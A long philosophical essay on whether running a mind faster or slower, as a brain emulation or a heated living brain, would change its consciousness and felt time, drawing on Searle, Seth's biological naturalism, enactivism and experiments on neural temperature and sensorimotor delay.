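People who complain that the room is slow might only mean that slowness makes a mind hard to recognise. That claim is plausible. In a time-lapse film, a climbing plant seems to search for support, but nobody walking past the plant notices this. A visitor to the Chinese room would see a man shuffling paper, and would have to wait for generations to see the pattern in his actions.

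But the film also shows that speed can make us see a mind where there probably isn't one. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that we are tempted to attribute consciousness to language models because we associate fluent language with human minds. A computer that answers quickly in Chinese is like Searle's room without the delay, and people still disagree about whether it understands. Our impressions of a machine may be no more reliable when it is fast than when it is slow.

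Searle's argument doesn't depend entirely on how the room looks from outside. The man knows that he doesn't understand Chinese, and he still wouldn't if he worked a trillion times faster. So the objection that the room is too slow helps only someone who already thinks that the whole system, rather than the man, could understand Chinese. It may also help against Searle's claim that the man could memorise everything. We can easily imagine someone learning a rule book, but a person who could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second in his head would be so unlike us that we have little idea what would be happening inside him.

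Others mean that a mind has to be fast enough to act. Seth takes intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and a very slow machine would fail in most of them. But only some tasks have deadlines, so a machine could take a century to prove a theorem and still succeed.

Saying that consciousness needs speed is a much bigger step. Suppose engineers run the woman in the simulated house a million times slower than normal. Each second of her life takes about 11.6 days, but her house slows down with her. Then the engineers replace her view of the house with a live picture of a real street. For her, day and night flash past almost 12 times a second, and she can't respond to anyone she sees.

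By Dennett's standard, she might no longer count as a mind in our world. But if she was conscious in the simulated house, it is hard to believe that she stops being conscious because her view has changed. It seems more likely that she has a very confusing experience. Dennett could accept this, because he left the question of machine consciousness for other works. He also complains that Searle confuses understanding with the conscious experience of understanding, and ignores the possibility that a system could understand something unconsciously.

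### Too slow to be light

The luminous room is less helpful to the step count view than it first appears. If the man moves the magnet up and down once every two seconds, he produces an electromagnetic wave, but he doesn't produce visible light. The difference isn't just that the wave is faint. Light delivers energy in packets called photons, and the energy of each photon is

*E* = *hf*,

where *h* is Planck's constant and *f* is the frequency. At 5 × 10¹⁴ cycles per second, a photon carries about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is enough to change the shape of a light-sensitive molecule in the eye. A photon from the waving magnet carries 10¹⁵ times less. A stronger magnet would produce more of these photons, but it still wouldn't light up the room.

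If consciousness depends on the rate of a process, as visible light does, the Chinese room could go through all the right steps and still have no experience because it was too slow. A functionalist might welcome this, since they would not have to say that water pipes can be conscious. But it would contradict the step count view, because the slow system takes as many steps as the fast one.

It could also rule out consciousness in fast minds. Multiplying the frequency of visible light by 1,000 produces X-rays, which we can't see either. If consciousness occurred only within a certain range of speeds, running the woman 1,000 times faster might take her out of that range.

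Someone who holds the step count view can reply that "visible" describes light's effect on our eyes. Radio waves, visible light and X-rays are all electromagnetic waves and obey the same equations. Perhaps a very slow mind is likewise still a mind, but one we can't easily detect.

To defend the comparison with visible light, a critic would have to find something that responds to brain processes at one rate but not at another, as the eye responds to electromagnetic waves only at certain frequencies. Gravitational collapse in the Penrose–Hameroff theory is one candidate, because it takes a fixed time for a given superposition. The Chinese room provides no such candidate, so the luminous room shows how speed could matter to consciousness but gives no reason to think that it does.

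### Storms and sums

Searle's examples of simulation are fires, storms and digestion, which all depend on particular physical effects. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with a program that simulates a pocket calculator's logic gates. If someone types in 2 + 2, the simulated calculator really does add the numbers. Digital money is likewise real money, although a digital tikka masala can't be eaten.

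Chandaria and colleagues explain that a simulation keeps the abstract relationships between a thing's states but discards its physical material. A simulated calculator is a real calculator because those relationships are all it takes to be one, but a simulated hurricane isn't a real hurricane because the material matters too. Chandaria and colleagues conclude that Searle's argument doesn't settle whether a simulated mind is a real mind, because Searle assumes that minds are like hurricanes. By the same reasoning, a functionalist can't settle the question just by pointing to the calculator.

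Seth, one of Chandaria's coauthors, makes a similar point using three terms. *Simulating* a brain process means describing it as a computation and running that computation on a digital computer. *Implementing* it means building something that reproduces more of how the process physically works, perhaps using brain-like hardware or living cells. *Realising* consciousness means actually producing it. A simulation is guaranteed to realise consciousness only if computation is sufficient for consciousness.

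Seth thinks a good enough simulation of intelligence may be real intelligence, because intelligence is mostly about what a system can do. He doubts this holds for consciousness, which he connects with being alive. He also considers the objection that a simulated storm would feel wet to someone inside the simulation. The storm would feel wet to the woman in the simulated house only if she could feel anything, which is the point in dispute.

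The comparison with storms also makes Searle's dismissal of speed less convincing. A slow calculation is still a calculation, but if everything in a hurricane of real air and water moved at a thousandth of the usual speed, we wouldn't call it a hurricane. A wind of 50 metres per second would become a drift of 5 centimetres per second, with a millionth of the kinetic energy. If consciousness depends on physical powers, as Searle thinks, those powers might also depend on how fast the process runs. Even if speed is irrelevant to whether a program is sufficient for a mind, he can't assume that it is irrelevant to whether a brain produces one.

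### Changing the speed

On Searle's view, changing the clock rate of the woman's emulation doesn't affect whether she experiences breakfast. The program doesn't give her that experience at normal speed, and running it 1,000 times faster only makes the computer manipulate the same meaningless symbols sooner.

Searle's argument doesn't settle what a whole-system speed-up would do to a living brain. The brain would have the right materials and organisation, but he would still have to ask whether chemical reactions running 1,000 times faster had the same power to cause a mind. He treats which physical systems have that power as an empirical question.

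Dennett's view has different consequences because it depends on whether a mind can keep up with its surroundings. A clock-rate change does no harm in the simulated house, where the surroundings speed up too. When only the mind's speed changes, slowing down is worse than speeding up. A mind that is too slow for its world can't catch up, so it may no longer count as a mind there, but a mind that is too fast can usually wait. If the woman runs 1,000 times faster than the people around her and controls a robot arm, she has 1,000 times as long to decide how to catch a falling mug. We can't tell from Dennett's argument how long the fall would feel to her, because catching the mug depends only on when the robot's hand gets there.

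## Can a living brain be sped up and stay the same mind?

Searle called his view biological naturalism. The neuroscientist Anil Seth now uses the name for the more specific claim that only living things can be conscious, although many may not be. Seth doesn't think life has to be made from carbon compounds, and he doesn't appeal to a life force.

Seth's main reason is that we can't separate what a brain does from what it is. Engineers keep a computer's software separate from its hardware so that the same program can run on different machines. Brains don't need to swap programs, so there was no selection pressure for this separation. If he is right, there is no program to copy from a brain and run faster, and speeding up a mind would require speeding up living tissue.

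### Replacing a neuron

A well-known thought experiment supports the opposite view. Surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with silicon devices that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. Her behaviour never changes, and it would be strange if her experience faded while she went on describing it as vividly as ever. So silicon devices that respond as neurons do seem to be enough for consciousness.

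Seth doubts that anyone could build such devices. He cites the philosopher Rosa Cao's example of nitric oxide, which carries signals between neurons. It passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon brain would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. He also cites evidence from Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels that some neurons fire partly to stop harmful by-products of their metabolism from building up. Peter Godfrey-Smith adds that metabolism, electromagnetic fields and fine differences in timing all affect how neurons behave. If the silicon brain lacked these influences, the woman's behaviour would change, and we would have less reason to think her experience stayed the same.

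Nitric oxide also shows why it is hard to speed up only part of a brain. The distance a molecule typically diffuses is proportional to the square root of the time elapsed. If neurons signalled 1,000 times faster but nitric oxide diffused as usual, a nitric oxide molecule would travel only about 1/32 as far between signals. Instead of 100 micrometres, for example, it would travel about 3, which is less than the width of most neurons' cell bodies.

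A functionalist can reply that a good emulation would include nitric oxide and speed it up with everything else. The calculation might be enormous, but that is a practical problem. In *On biological and artificial consciousness*, a talk about their work, Milinkovic and Aru argue that we should find out what cells and groups of neurons can compute before we speculate about conscious machines. In a paper with the same main title, they propose that brains compute in a way that combines separate events with continuous change and depends on the brain's limited energy supply. If consciousness requires this kind of computation, a digital copy of the brain's activity might not be enough.

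### Seth's argument about time

Seth notes in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that an algorithm fixes the order of its steps but not how long they take. He argues that living things can't wait indefinitely between steps. Disorder tends to increase, so a cell has to keep using energy to rebuild its parts and maintain its membrane. Seth concludes that continuous physical time matters to brains in a way it doesn't to algorithms.

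He acknowledges that computers have to resist disorder too. A typical memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to restore the charge many times a second. The contrast is between a living thing and an algorithm, and a functionalist can point out that a running emulation is also a physical process that needs a constant supply of power.

Still, Seth points to a real difference between an emulation and a living brain. Engineers could pause an emulation and restart it 1,000 years later, as in Shiller's example, but a person whose heart stops loses consciousness within seconds, and her brain begins to suffer permanent damage within minutes.

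This doesn't show that her brain has to run at its usual pace. Suppose that damage *D* builds up in a cell at a rate *a*, and that the cell repairs a fraction *r* of the damage per second. Then

d*D*/d*t* = *a* − *rD*,

and the damage settles at *a*/*r*. If damage and repair both happen 1,000 times faster, it settles at 1,000*a*/1,000*r*, which is the same level. If only the damage happens faster, it settles at a level 1,000 times higher and the cell probably dies. To stay alive, a cell has to repair itself fast enough to keep up with the damage, but it could do this at many different speeds.

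The claim that a living brain can't stop needs qualifying. During some heart operations, surgeons cool a patient to around 20°C and stop her circulation for up to about half an hour. Her brain's electrical activity can disappear, yet she can wake up with her memories and personality intact. The cold slows her brain's activity and also the damage from lack of blood flow. Seth could reply that her cells are still alive and that she isn't conscious during the operation. But if the same mind can return after such an interruption, it doesn't depend on uninterrupted normal brain activity.

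The argument also doesn't fully connect life to consciousness, since digestion needs continuous physical time too and nobody thinks it is conscious. Seth adds that experience itself flows rather than jumping from one state to the next. However, Herzog thinks percepts change in jumps, and Comolatti and colleagues try to explain how a single state could seem to flow. We can't work out how many seconds an experience must last from either the need to stay alive or the apparent flow of experience.

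### Which part of life matters?

A biological theory could specify a pace for experience if it identified the process that experience depends on. Seth's main candidate for this process is prediction. He thinks perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals, and that the brain uses its prediction errors to improve that guess. Its most important predictions are about the body, because they help it control things like heart rate and blood oxygen. Seth thinks these predictions underlie emotions, and perhaps a basic feeling of being alive.

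Seth traces this process down to single cells using the free energy principle. According to this principle, living things survive by staying in the states they expect to be in, which means minimising surprise. He connects the principle with autopoiesis, in which living things continually produce their own parts.

If experience depends on regulating a body, the body's pace relative to the brain matters. Suppose engineers ran a woman's brain 1,000 times faster but left the rest of her body alone. To her, about 17 minutes would pass between heartbeats. She might feel as though her body had almost stopped, so on Seth's theory her emotions would probably change a great deal. If her body sped up as much as her brain, its signals would seem to her to arrive at their usual rate.

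Several critics think Seth hasn't shown that consciousness depends on any of these processes. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* uses a test from the philosopher Leonard Dung, under which Seth must identify a property that only living things can have and give a reason to think consciousness requires it. The review also quotes Matthias Michel's reply that sponges, bacteria and yeast may minimise free energy too, and that we keep breathing under general anaesthesia. Stephen Fleming and Nicholas Shea object that the brain probably uses prediction for unconscious processing as well. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that a robot could maintain itself in the way autopoiesis requires, so this property might not be unique to living things.

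Some biological naturalists also reject Seth's emphasis on prediction. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) gives the example of a male funnel-web spider that spends most of his life in a den. Staying there would minimize surprises, but he has to leave to mate. Corals release eggs and sperm into the sea and have to time the release to match other corals. A coral never finds out whether it succeeded, so good timing can't help it by making its future sensations more predictable. Godfrey-Smith concludes that perception and prediction serve action, not the other way round.

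In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner says he thinks engineers could build machines with most of the properties Seth describes. He mentions electronic systems that use continuous change and precise timing, including BrainScaleS. Its circuits imitate neurons with voltages that vary continuously, typically about 10,000 times faster than in a brain. If continuous change and precise timing were enough for consciousness, a large enough machine of this kind might be conscious at 10,000 times our speed.

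Kleiner says this leaves biological naturalists with a dilemma. If they choose a property that engineers can copy, they may have to accept that a machine is conscious. If they keep choosing properties that machines currently lack, they will have to revise their theory each time engineers build something new. To avoid this, he suggests defining biological naturalism as the claim that no mathematical description captures what makes organisms conscious. But then we couldn't use equations to show that a sped-up brain would have the same experience. Even if every voltage and chemical concentration went through the same changes 1,000 times faster, the equations describing them might leave out whatever makes the brain conscious.

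Seth published his response to the commentators in 2026 as *The stuff matters*. His original article already accepts part of what they say. In it, he admits that his case isn't conclusive and leaves open what distinguishes conscious living things from unconscious ones. He also accepts that a more detailed functional description might explain the properties of living matter, but he thinks life would still matter because those functions would be what makes something alive. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the material is irrelevant, but it doesn't identify which living process sets the pace of experience or establish whether that pace could change.

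### Warming and cooling the brain

Changing a living brain's temperature can alter its speed a little, though nobody can make one run 1,000 times faster. Biologists measure the effect with Q₁₀, the factor by which a process speeds up when the temperature rises by 10°C. A process with a Q₁₀ of 2 runs twice as fast when warmed by 10°C and about 1.4 times as fast when warmed by 5°C.

In 2008, Michael Long and Michale Fee cooled parts of the zebra finch's brain to find out what sets the tempo of its song. When they used a small device to cool an area called HVC on both sides of the brain, the song slowed by up to 45 percent. Short sounds and longer sequences both stretched, but the sounds otherwise changed only slightly. Cooling RA, an area that HVC sends signals to, had no detectable effect on the song's timing. This suggests that activity in HVC helps set the tempo.

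Finches also speed up their songs naturally. In 2012, Dmitriy Aronov and Fee reported that a male's brain warms up when he sees a female, and that this largely explains why he sings slightly faster to her than he does alone. These experiments show that a complex behaviour can speed up or slow down while keeping much of its structure, but not that the bird's experience changes speed too. When researchers cool only HVC, the parts of the brain the bird hears with stay at their normal temperature, so he may hear himself singing slowly.

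Swordfish hunt in deep, cold water, and a modified eye muscle helps them see faster by keeping their eyes and brain 10 to 15 degrees warmer than the sea. In 2005, Kerstin Fritsches, Richard Brill and Eric Warrant measured how well swordfish retinas followed flickering light at different temperatures. They concluded that warm eyes could have more than ten times the temporal resolution of eyes as cold as the water, depending on the depth. A tenfold improvement over 15 degrees would imply a Q₁₀ of about 4.6. The effect is large, but it was measured in the retina, so it has the same limits as other flicker evidence.

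Temperature also seems to affect how people judge time. In the 1930s, the physiologist Hudson Hoagland asked his wife, who had a fever, to count to 60 at what she thought was one number per second. She counted faster when her temperature was higher. In 1966, Alan Baddeley gave divers a similar task and found that they counted more slowly after getting cold in the sea. John Wearden and Ian Penton-Voak reviewed the research in 1995 and found that subjective time generally ran faster when people were warmer than normal. It ran slower when they were colder, but researchers found this less often.

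One explanation is that the brain has an internal clock that depends on temperature. If the clock had a Q₁₀ of 2, a fever of 3 degrees would make it run 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as fast. A person counting to 60 would finish in about 49 seconds. But as in the alpha stimulation experiment, she would be comparing a fast clock with a memory of a slower one, so her counting measures only judged duration. Discomfort from the fever and any change in her attention might also affect her counting without changing how long the minute felt.

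### Why heat doesn't speed everything up equally

For a chemical reaction to happen, molecules usually need a minimum amount of energy, called the activation energy. Heating gives more of them enough. The reaction's rate is approximately proportional to

e^(−*E*/*RT*),

where *E* is the activation energy, *R* is the gas constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. The larger *E* is, the more a reaction speeds up when it gets warmer. Diffusion through water speeds up much less than most reactions do. The body's 24-hour clock hardly speeds up at all, because its reactions compensate for changes in temperature.

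The table uses typical values of Q₁₀. The last column shows what would happen if someone could heat a brain until its ion channels opened and closed 1,000 times faster. With a Q₁₀ of 3, this would mean heating the brain by about 63°C, to 100°C.

| Process | Q₁₀ | Speed at 42°C compared with 37°C | Speed at 100°C compared with 37°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ion channels opening and closing | 3 | 1.73 times | 1,000 times |
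| A typical enzyme reaction | 2 | 1.41 times | 78 times |
| Diffusion through water | 1.3 | 1.14 times | 5 times |
| The 24-hour clock | 1 | No change | No change |

The last column is only an illustration, since the brain's proteins would stop working long before 100°C. But even at 42°C, close to the highest body temperature people usually survive, ion channels would speed up about 50 percent more than diffusion. Heating a brain therefore changes the ratios between its processes, so even a small rise in temperature isn't a whole-system speed-up.

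Speeding up a neuron by warming it can stop it from working. In 1949, Alan Hodgkin and Bernard Katz found that warming a squid's giant nerve fibre made its electrical spikes briefer and smaller, until the fibre stopped producing them at roughly 35 to 40°C. Sodium channels start a spike by letting sodium into the fibre, and other channels end it. When the fibre is too warm, those other channels act so quickly that the spike can't build up.

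Lamont Tang, Eve Marder and colleagues studied a group of neurons that controls part of a crab's stomach. In 2010, they reported that warming these neurons from 7 to 23°C made their rhythm about four times faster, but each type of neuron still fired at almost the same point in the cycle. The electrical currents they measured had Q₁₀ values from 1.8 to 4, so the timing held even though not every process sped up equally. In computer models, the timing was easier to preserve when the values were all close to 2. The real rhythm broke down at higher temperatures.

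This is probably the closest anyone has come to observing a whole-system speed-up in living neurons, although the circuit is small and the speed-up was only fourfold. Crabs live in water whose temperature varies, so their neurons have evolved to cope with the changes. Human brains stay within a few degrees of 37°C and have had much less need for this ability.

Energy would be a problem even if every process sped up equally. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If each signal and repair took as much energy as before, a brain running 1,000 times faster would use 20,000 watts. Without cooling, it would warm by about 4 degrees per second. The heart would have to supply 1,000 times as much oxygen and sugar per second, and blood that normally leaves the heart at about a metre per second would leave at about 1,000 metres per second.

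### What could run faster?

On Seth's view, the woman's emulation has no experience at any clock rate, because its simulated metabolism doesn't keep anything alive.

A living person's brain could run slightly faster, but a fever of 42°C would speed up its ion channels by less than a factor of two, and would be more likely to make her delirious than to let her think normally at a faster rate. If every process in her brain and body could somehow run 1,000 times faster, she would still be alive, regulating her body, repairing her cells and producing her own parts. Seth's arguments give no clear reason to think that she would lose consciousness, or that her breakfast would seem shorter to her.

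An artificial system might also meet the biological requirement. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) argue that consciousness depends on physical activity grounded in metabolism, but they leave open whether we could build something with such activity. Seth thinks a conscious AI would need to be alive in some sense. *Diverse Intelligence*, a commentary on his article, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials as a reason to doubt that we can set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

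The pace of such a system would depend on its metabolism. If it used energy and rebuilt its parts ten times as fast as our cells do, and its control of its own body kept up, it might have ten times as much experience in an hour as we do. A faster processor wouldn't increase this if its metabolism stayed the same, just as buying a faster laptop doesn't give a person more experience in an hour.

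## Does a faster mind need a faster world?

According to two theories, a person's surroundings are part of the process underlying her experience, and not only a source of signals for her brain. In the sensorimotor theory, seeing is a skill that people exercise by moving around and looking at things. Enactivism is the broader view that a mind is the activity of a whole living body dealing with its surroundings. If either theory is right, speeding up only the brain would leave part of that process running at its old speed.

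### Seeing as a skill

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, ask why seeing feels so different from hearing, when both depend on nerve signals to the brain. They answer that the signals change in different ways when a person moves. If she turns her eyes, the image on each retina shifts and distorts. If she walks forward, it expands, and if she blinks, it goes blank. Blinking does nothing to a sound, but turning her head changes how much sooner it reaches one ear than the other. O'Regan and Noë call these regularities sensorimotor contingencies.

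Objects have their own contingencies. If someone moves her eyes along a very long straight line, its image on her retinas stays the same, but the image changes if she looks above the line. O'Regan and Noë think the brain could use this rule to recognise straightness, however distorted the image is.

On their theory, a person sees something only while using practical knowledge of such rules. They compare this to a blind person holding a bottle. He feels a whole bottle, though his hand touches only parts of it, because he is ready for what he would feel if his hand slid up to the neck. To be aware of what she sees, a person also has to use it in thinking and planning. A driver who is busy talking can follow the car ahead without being aware that it is red.

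None of this requires a living body. One of O'Regan and Noë's examples is a missile guidance system that accounts for the way its target's image shifts when the missile turns. They say a machine could have visual awareness if it also used such a skill for thought and planning.

### Cause or part?

Enactivists usually do require a living body. Francisco Varela developed their approach with Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch in a 1991 book. Enactivists often use the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Sugar is food only because the bacterium needs it to stay alive, so the bacterium's activity gives its surroundings meaning. *Making sense of sense making* calls this sense-making and treats it as the basis of cognition.

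The bacterium finds sugar by comparing the level it senses now with the level a few seconds ago. If its internal chemistry ran 1,000 times faster but it still swam at about 20 micrometres per second, it would be comparing places less than a tenth of a micrometre apart. The sugar levels there would be almost identical, so the bacterium could no longer tell which way to go.

Thompson's *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience* distinguishes three levels of this activity in people: the body's self-regulation, the link between movement and sensation, and interaction with other people. A brain that ran much faster than its body and the world around it would be out of sync at all three levels.

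Almost everyone agrees that a person's body and surroundings affect her experience. Enactivists add that the body and surroundings are part of what makes up the experience. The difference is like that between a tennis player's coach, who affects the match, and her opponent, who is part of it.

The philosopher Ned Block accepts only the causal claim. He thinks the experience would occur whenever the right pattern of brain activity did, even in a bodiless brain that had come together by chance. O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *What it is like to see*, hold instead that experience consists in interacting with the environment, and that brain processes make this interaction possible. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, compare Block's brain to a stomach outside a body, which might go through all its usual states but wouldn't be digesting anything.

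Andy Clark's argument from timing favours Block. Conscious experience may depend on groups of neurons firing within a few milliseconds of each other. The body moves too slowly to take part in events that fast, so Clark suggests it only supplies the brain with material. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that light gets through the eye much faster than brain areas can coordinate their activity. This doesn't really answer Clark, because his argument is about movement, and even a quick eye movement takes tens of milliseconds.

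Their better reply is that fast brain activity could be a necessary part of perception without being all of it. A violin string vibrates hundreds of times during one stroke of the bow, but the bow's movement is still part of playing the violin.

If Block is right, the surroundings of a sped-up brain matter only because of the signals they send it, and any other source that sent the same signals on the right schedule would work just as well. Enactivists think the source of the signals matters too.

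### When the world lags behind

Suppose the woman leaves the simulated house and controls a robot in an ordinary kitchen, while her emulation runs at 1,000 times normal speed. She makes the robot press a light switch, and the light comes on 200 milliseconds later. For her, the wait is 200 seconds, about as long as a radio signal takes to reach Mars when the planet is close to Earth. The robot also seems slow. If its arm takes half a second to reach the switch, she waits more than eight minutes.

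Some of the rules that O'Regan and Noë describe still hold, even though the kitchen's signals haven't sped up with her. If the robot's camera turns 30 degrees to the left, the kitchen shifts 30 degrees to the right in her view, however long the turn takes. The rule about straight lines also holds at any speed.

The link between deciding to move and seeing the result breaks. She decides to look at the window, and her view moves slowly sideways for the next few minutes. O'Regan and Noë's theory requires that she be exercising her skill now, but it is unclear what "now" means when each glance takes several minutes.

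She could learn some new links. O'Regan and Noë imagine engineers exploring the wreck of the *Titanic* with a remote-controlled vessel when a sea monster mixes up the connections in its control cable. The engineers could work out what each button now does by pressing it and watching what changes on their screens. The woman's problem is more like that of the engineers who drive rovers on Mars. They send a batch of commands, wait, and study the pictures that come back. They learn a lot about Mars this way, but they don't see it as they see their own desks. On the sensorimotor theory, her experience of the kitchen might become more like examining a series of photographs.

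Enactivists would expect speeding up a mind to change more than how the kitchen looks. Gallagher, Hutto and colleagues argue in *The brain as part of an enactive system* that when someone's body, environment or social situation changes, the whole system responds. If a friend in the kitchen nodded half a second after the woman spoke, the nod would seem to her to come more than eight minutes later. She might start to treat face-to-face conversation like correspondence.

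### Getting used to a delay

Experiments show that people can adapt to small delays between an action and its result. In *Sensorimotor Adaptation to Violations of Temporal Contiguity*, Cunningham, Billock and Tsou (2001) had people use a mouse to steer a small aeroplane through obstacles on a screen. The plane fell at a fixed speed, so they couldn't make the task easier by slowing down. An extra delay of 200 milliseconds made them crash more often. They improved with practice, but when the delay was removed, they did worse than they had before it was added, which suggests they had adjusted to the new timing. But other researchers who repeated the experiment with 20 people found no significant after-effect.

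*Motor-Sensory Recalibration Leads to an Illusory Reversal of Action and Sensation* (Stetson, Cui and colleagues, 2006) measured perceived timing more directly. People pressed a key, saw a flash and reported which came first. In one block of trials, the flash usually came 35 milliseconds after the keypress, the shortest delay the computer allowed. In another, it usually came 135 milliseconds after. On the remaining trials of each block, the flash came at an unexpected time before or after the keypress.

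After getting used to the longer delay, people often reported that an early flash had come before they pressed the key, although it had really come after. The point at which the two seemed simultaneous moved later by 44 milliseconds on average, and it moved in that direction for 24 of the 25 participants. When the key instead rose and tapped a person's finger, the shift was only 16 milliseconds, so the effect depended largely on the person's own action. Longer delays had less effect:

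| Extra delay | Average shift | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 44 milliseconds | Yes |
| 250 milliseconds | 30 milliseconds | No |
| 500 milliseconds | 13 milliseconds | No |
| 1,000 milliseconds | −4 milliseconds | No |

Stetson and colleagues suggest that the brain expects the results of an action to follow immediately, and adjusts its sense of timing to fit. After a long enough delay, it no longer treats the flash as a result of the keypress, so it does not adjust.

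Touch can adapt to a delay too. People usually feel a touch from their own hand as weaker than the same touch from someone else, because their brains predict it. Kilteni and colleagues (2019) had 30 people tap one index finger with the other through a device that could delay the touch. After 500 taps with a delay of 100 milliseconds, the participants' brains had begun to predict the touch at the later time.

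But even short delays can slow learning. In 1995, Shigeru Kitazawa and colleagues studied people who were learning to point accurately while wearing prisms that shifted their view sideways. They estimated that showing people the result of each movement 50 milliseconds late halved how fast they learned.

These results apply only to small speed-ups. To someone running about four times faster, the computer's ordinary 35-millisecond delay would seem like 135 milliseconds, so she might adapt as Stetson's participants did. At 1,000 times normal speed, it would seem like 35 seconds. If the emulation reproduces the original brain's ability to adapt, it should also reproduce the limits of that ability, measured in the woman's own time. At 1,000 times normal speed, a delay of a quarter of a second for her is a quarter of a millisecond in the kitchen.

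Besides delaying the results of her actions, a speed-up also makes the woman watch everything happen 1,000 times more slowly, whereas the participants' hands and the objects on their screens moved at their usual speeds.

Even successful adaptation may be incomplete. Stetson and colleagues scanned people's brains and found that a frontal region involved in detecting conflicts was most active when people wrongly thought the flash had come first. They suggest that the brain had kept an older estimate of the timing, which conflicted with the new one.

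Still, nobody in these experiments stopped being conscious when the timing changed. The experiments are good evidence that timing affects how people perceive their actions, which Block can accept, but they don't show that prompt responses from the world are part of what experience is.

### How much can she do before the mug lands?

The philosopher Simon Prosser uses an enactivist theory of perception to explain felt duration. On this theory, people see things partly in terms of what they could do with them, so a nearby cup looks like something to pick up. As Mogensen describes Prosser's account, how long an event feels depends on the possibilities for action a person perceives during it. When someone perceives more possibilities than usual in a second, that second seems to pass more slowly.

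This predicts different things for a fast mind depending on her body. A mug takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre. An ordinary person needs about 0.2 seconds to react, which leaves 0.25 seconds to move. The woman reacts in 0.0002 seconds, so she has almost the full 0.45 seconds to move. But if her robot arm is no faster than a human arm, she can move only about 1.8 times as much as an ordinary person before the mug lands.

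If felt duration depends on the movements a person could make, the fall should feel less than twice as long to her as to an ordinary person. On the speed-of-thought theory, it should feel about 1,000 times as long. Prosser's account would also give that figure if the arm were 1,000 times faster too, or if mental acts such as shifting her attention counted as actions.

It is hard to see why a slow arm should make so much difference to how the fall feels. Someone watching a mug fall in a film can't catch it, but the fall still seems to take time. A defender of Prosser could reply that the viewer sees the mug as something she could catch if it were really there. That is plausible for a mug, but less so for a piece of music or a headache.

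Mogensen thinks his objection to the speed-of-thought theory also applies here. Even if Prosser is right about felt duration, being able to perform more actions during a pain doesn't by itself make the pain worse.

### Speeding up the surroundings too

Engineers could restore the timing by putting the woman back in the simulated house. A simulated light switch would respond after 200 milliseconds of her time, or 0.2 milliseconds by an outside clock. Her view would shift as quickly as she expected when she turned her head, and she could do as much as usual before a falling mug landed. But everyone she talked to would have to run at her speed.

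A functionalist will say that this restores everything that matters. The woman explores the house by moving, uses what she learns and makes plans, which seems to be all that O'Regan and Noë's theory requires. They describe the world as an outside memory, because people can look at something again instead of storing a detailed picture of it. The simulated house could also serve as an outside memory, since the program stores the house's contents separately from her simulated brain.

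Thompson and Cosmelli's argument about a brain in a vat gives enactivists a reason to doubt this. Philosophers have long imagined a brain that a computer stimulates so skilfully that its experiences are just like those of a person with a body. Thompson and Cosmelli ask what the vat would need in order to work:

- It would have to supply blood or a similar fluid, and send more to whichever parts of the brain were busiest. The brain generates much of its own activity, so nobody could plan the supply in advance, and the brain and the vat would have to regulate each other.
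- It would have to stimulate the optic nerves in a way that matched every eye movement the brain tried to make. Thompson and Cosmelli cite Dennett's argument that this is too much for any computer to calculate, and that there are too many possible responses to store.

They conclude that the brain would need sense organs and limbs that were "synthetic, not virtual". The vat would then be a body, and the supposedly isolated brain would belong to a creature living in the world.

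The argument is stronger for a living brain than for an emulation. A living brain keeps running while a computer works out what to show it next, but engineers can pause the woman's emulation without her noticing. The program also doesn't have to store every possible view, since it can calculate each one as she turns, as a video game does.

Thompson and Cosmelli also define a body by its organisation, not by what it is made of, so a functionalist can say that the woman's simulated body qualifies. But they require a body to sustain itself and to control its exchange with the outside world. They could object that the simulated body does neither, because its metabolism and its kitchen are only simulated.

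Their argument doesn't prove that the body is part of experience. They accept the philosopher Susan Hurley's point that experience could depend only on the state of the brain, even if nobody could explain that state without considering the body. Such dependence on the brain would be enough to support Block's position.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith object to simulated surroundings for a different reason. As Campero and colleagues summarise it, consciousness depends on chaotic interactions between brain, body and environment, which a digital computer can only approximate. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow quickly. If a rounding error of one part in 10¹⁶ doubled every tenth of a second of the woman's time, then after 53 doublings, or 5.3 seconds, it would be about as large as the quantity being calculated. She might soon reach for the jam when the original woman would have reached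 for the honey.

But a real brain would also diverge from its original path if a few of its molecules moved differently, and nobody thinks this would make the person unconscious. For the woman to have a typical morning, the simulation has to behave like a brain, but it doesn't have to predict exactly what her original brain would have done.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that some equations have solutions no digital computer can calculate, as Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved. Campero and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the brain does anything that a digital computer can't calculate and, if so, whether consciousness needs it. Either way, the clock rate doesn't matter, because the program makes the same approximations at any speed. Speeding up the whole system avoids the problem, because a real brain, body and kitchen would still affect one another physically.

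### Dreams

Dreams are a problem for the view that experience requires a continuing exchange with the world. In the most vivid ones, a sleeper's eyes are closed, most of her muscles are almost paralysed, and few outside signals affect what she experiences, yet she can still seem to walk through a house and look around.

O'Regan and Noë note that blinking has no effect in a dream, and say that we then feel that something unusual is happening. But many people notice nothing strange until they wake up. A defender of the sensorimotor theory could say instead that dreamers rely on what they learned about seeing while awake. An emulation copied from an adult's brain would have the same knowledge.

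Thompson and Cosmelli treat dreaming as one way a living body regulates itself. The sleeper is still breathing, and her brain is still helping to control her heart. This is a good defense of the body's role in consciousness, but it makes the outside world less important. An enactivist could still say that seeing a kitchen, unlike dreaming of one, requires a real kitchen. If the woman in the simulated house met the other requirements for consciousness, she might then be like a dreamer, who can be frightened by things that aren't real.

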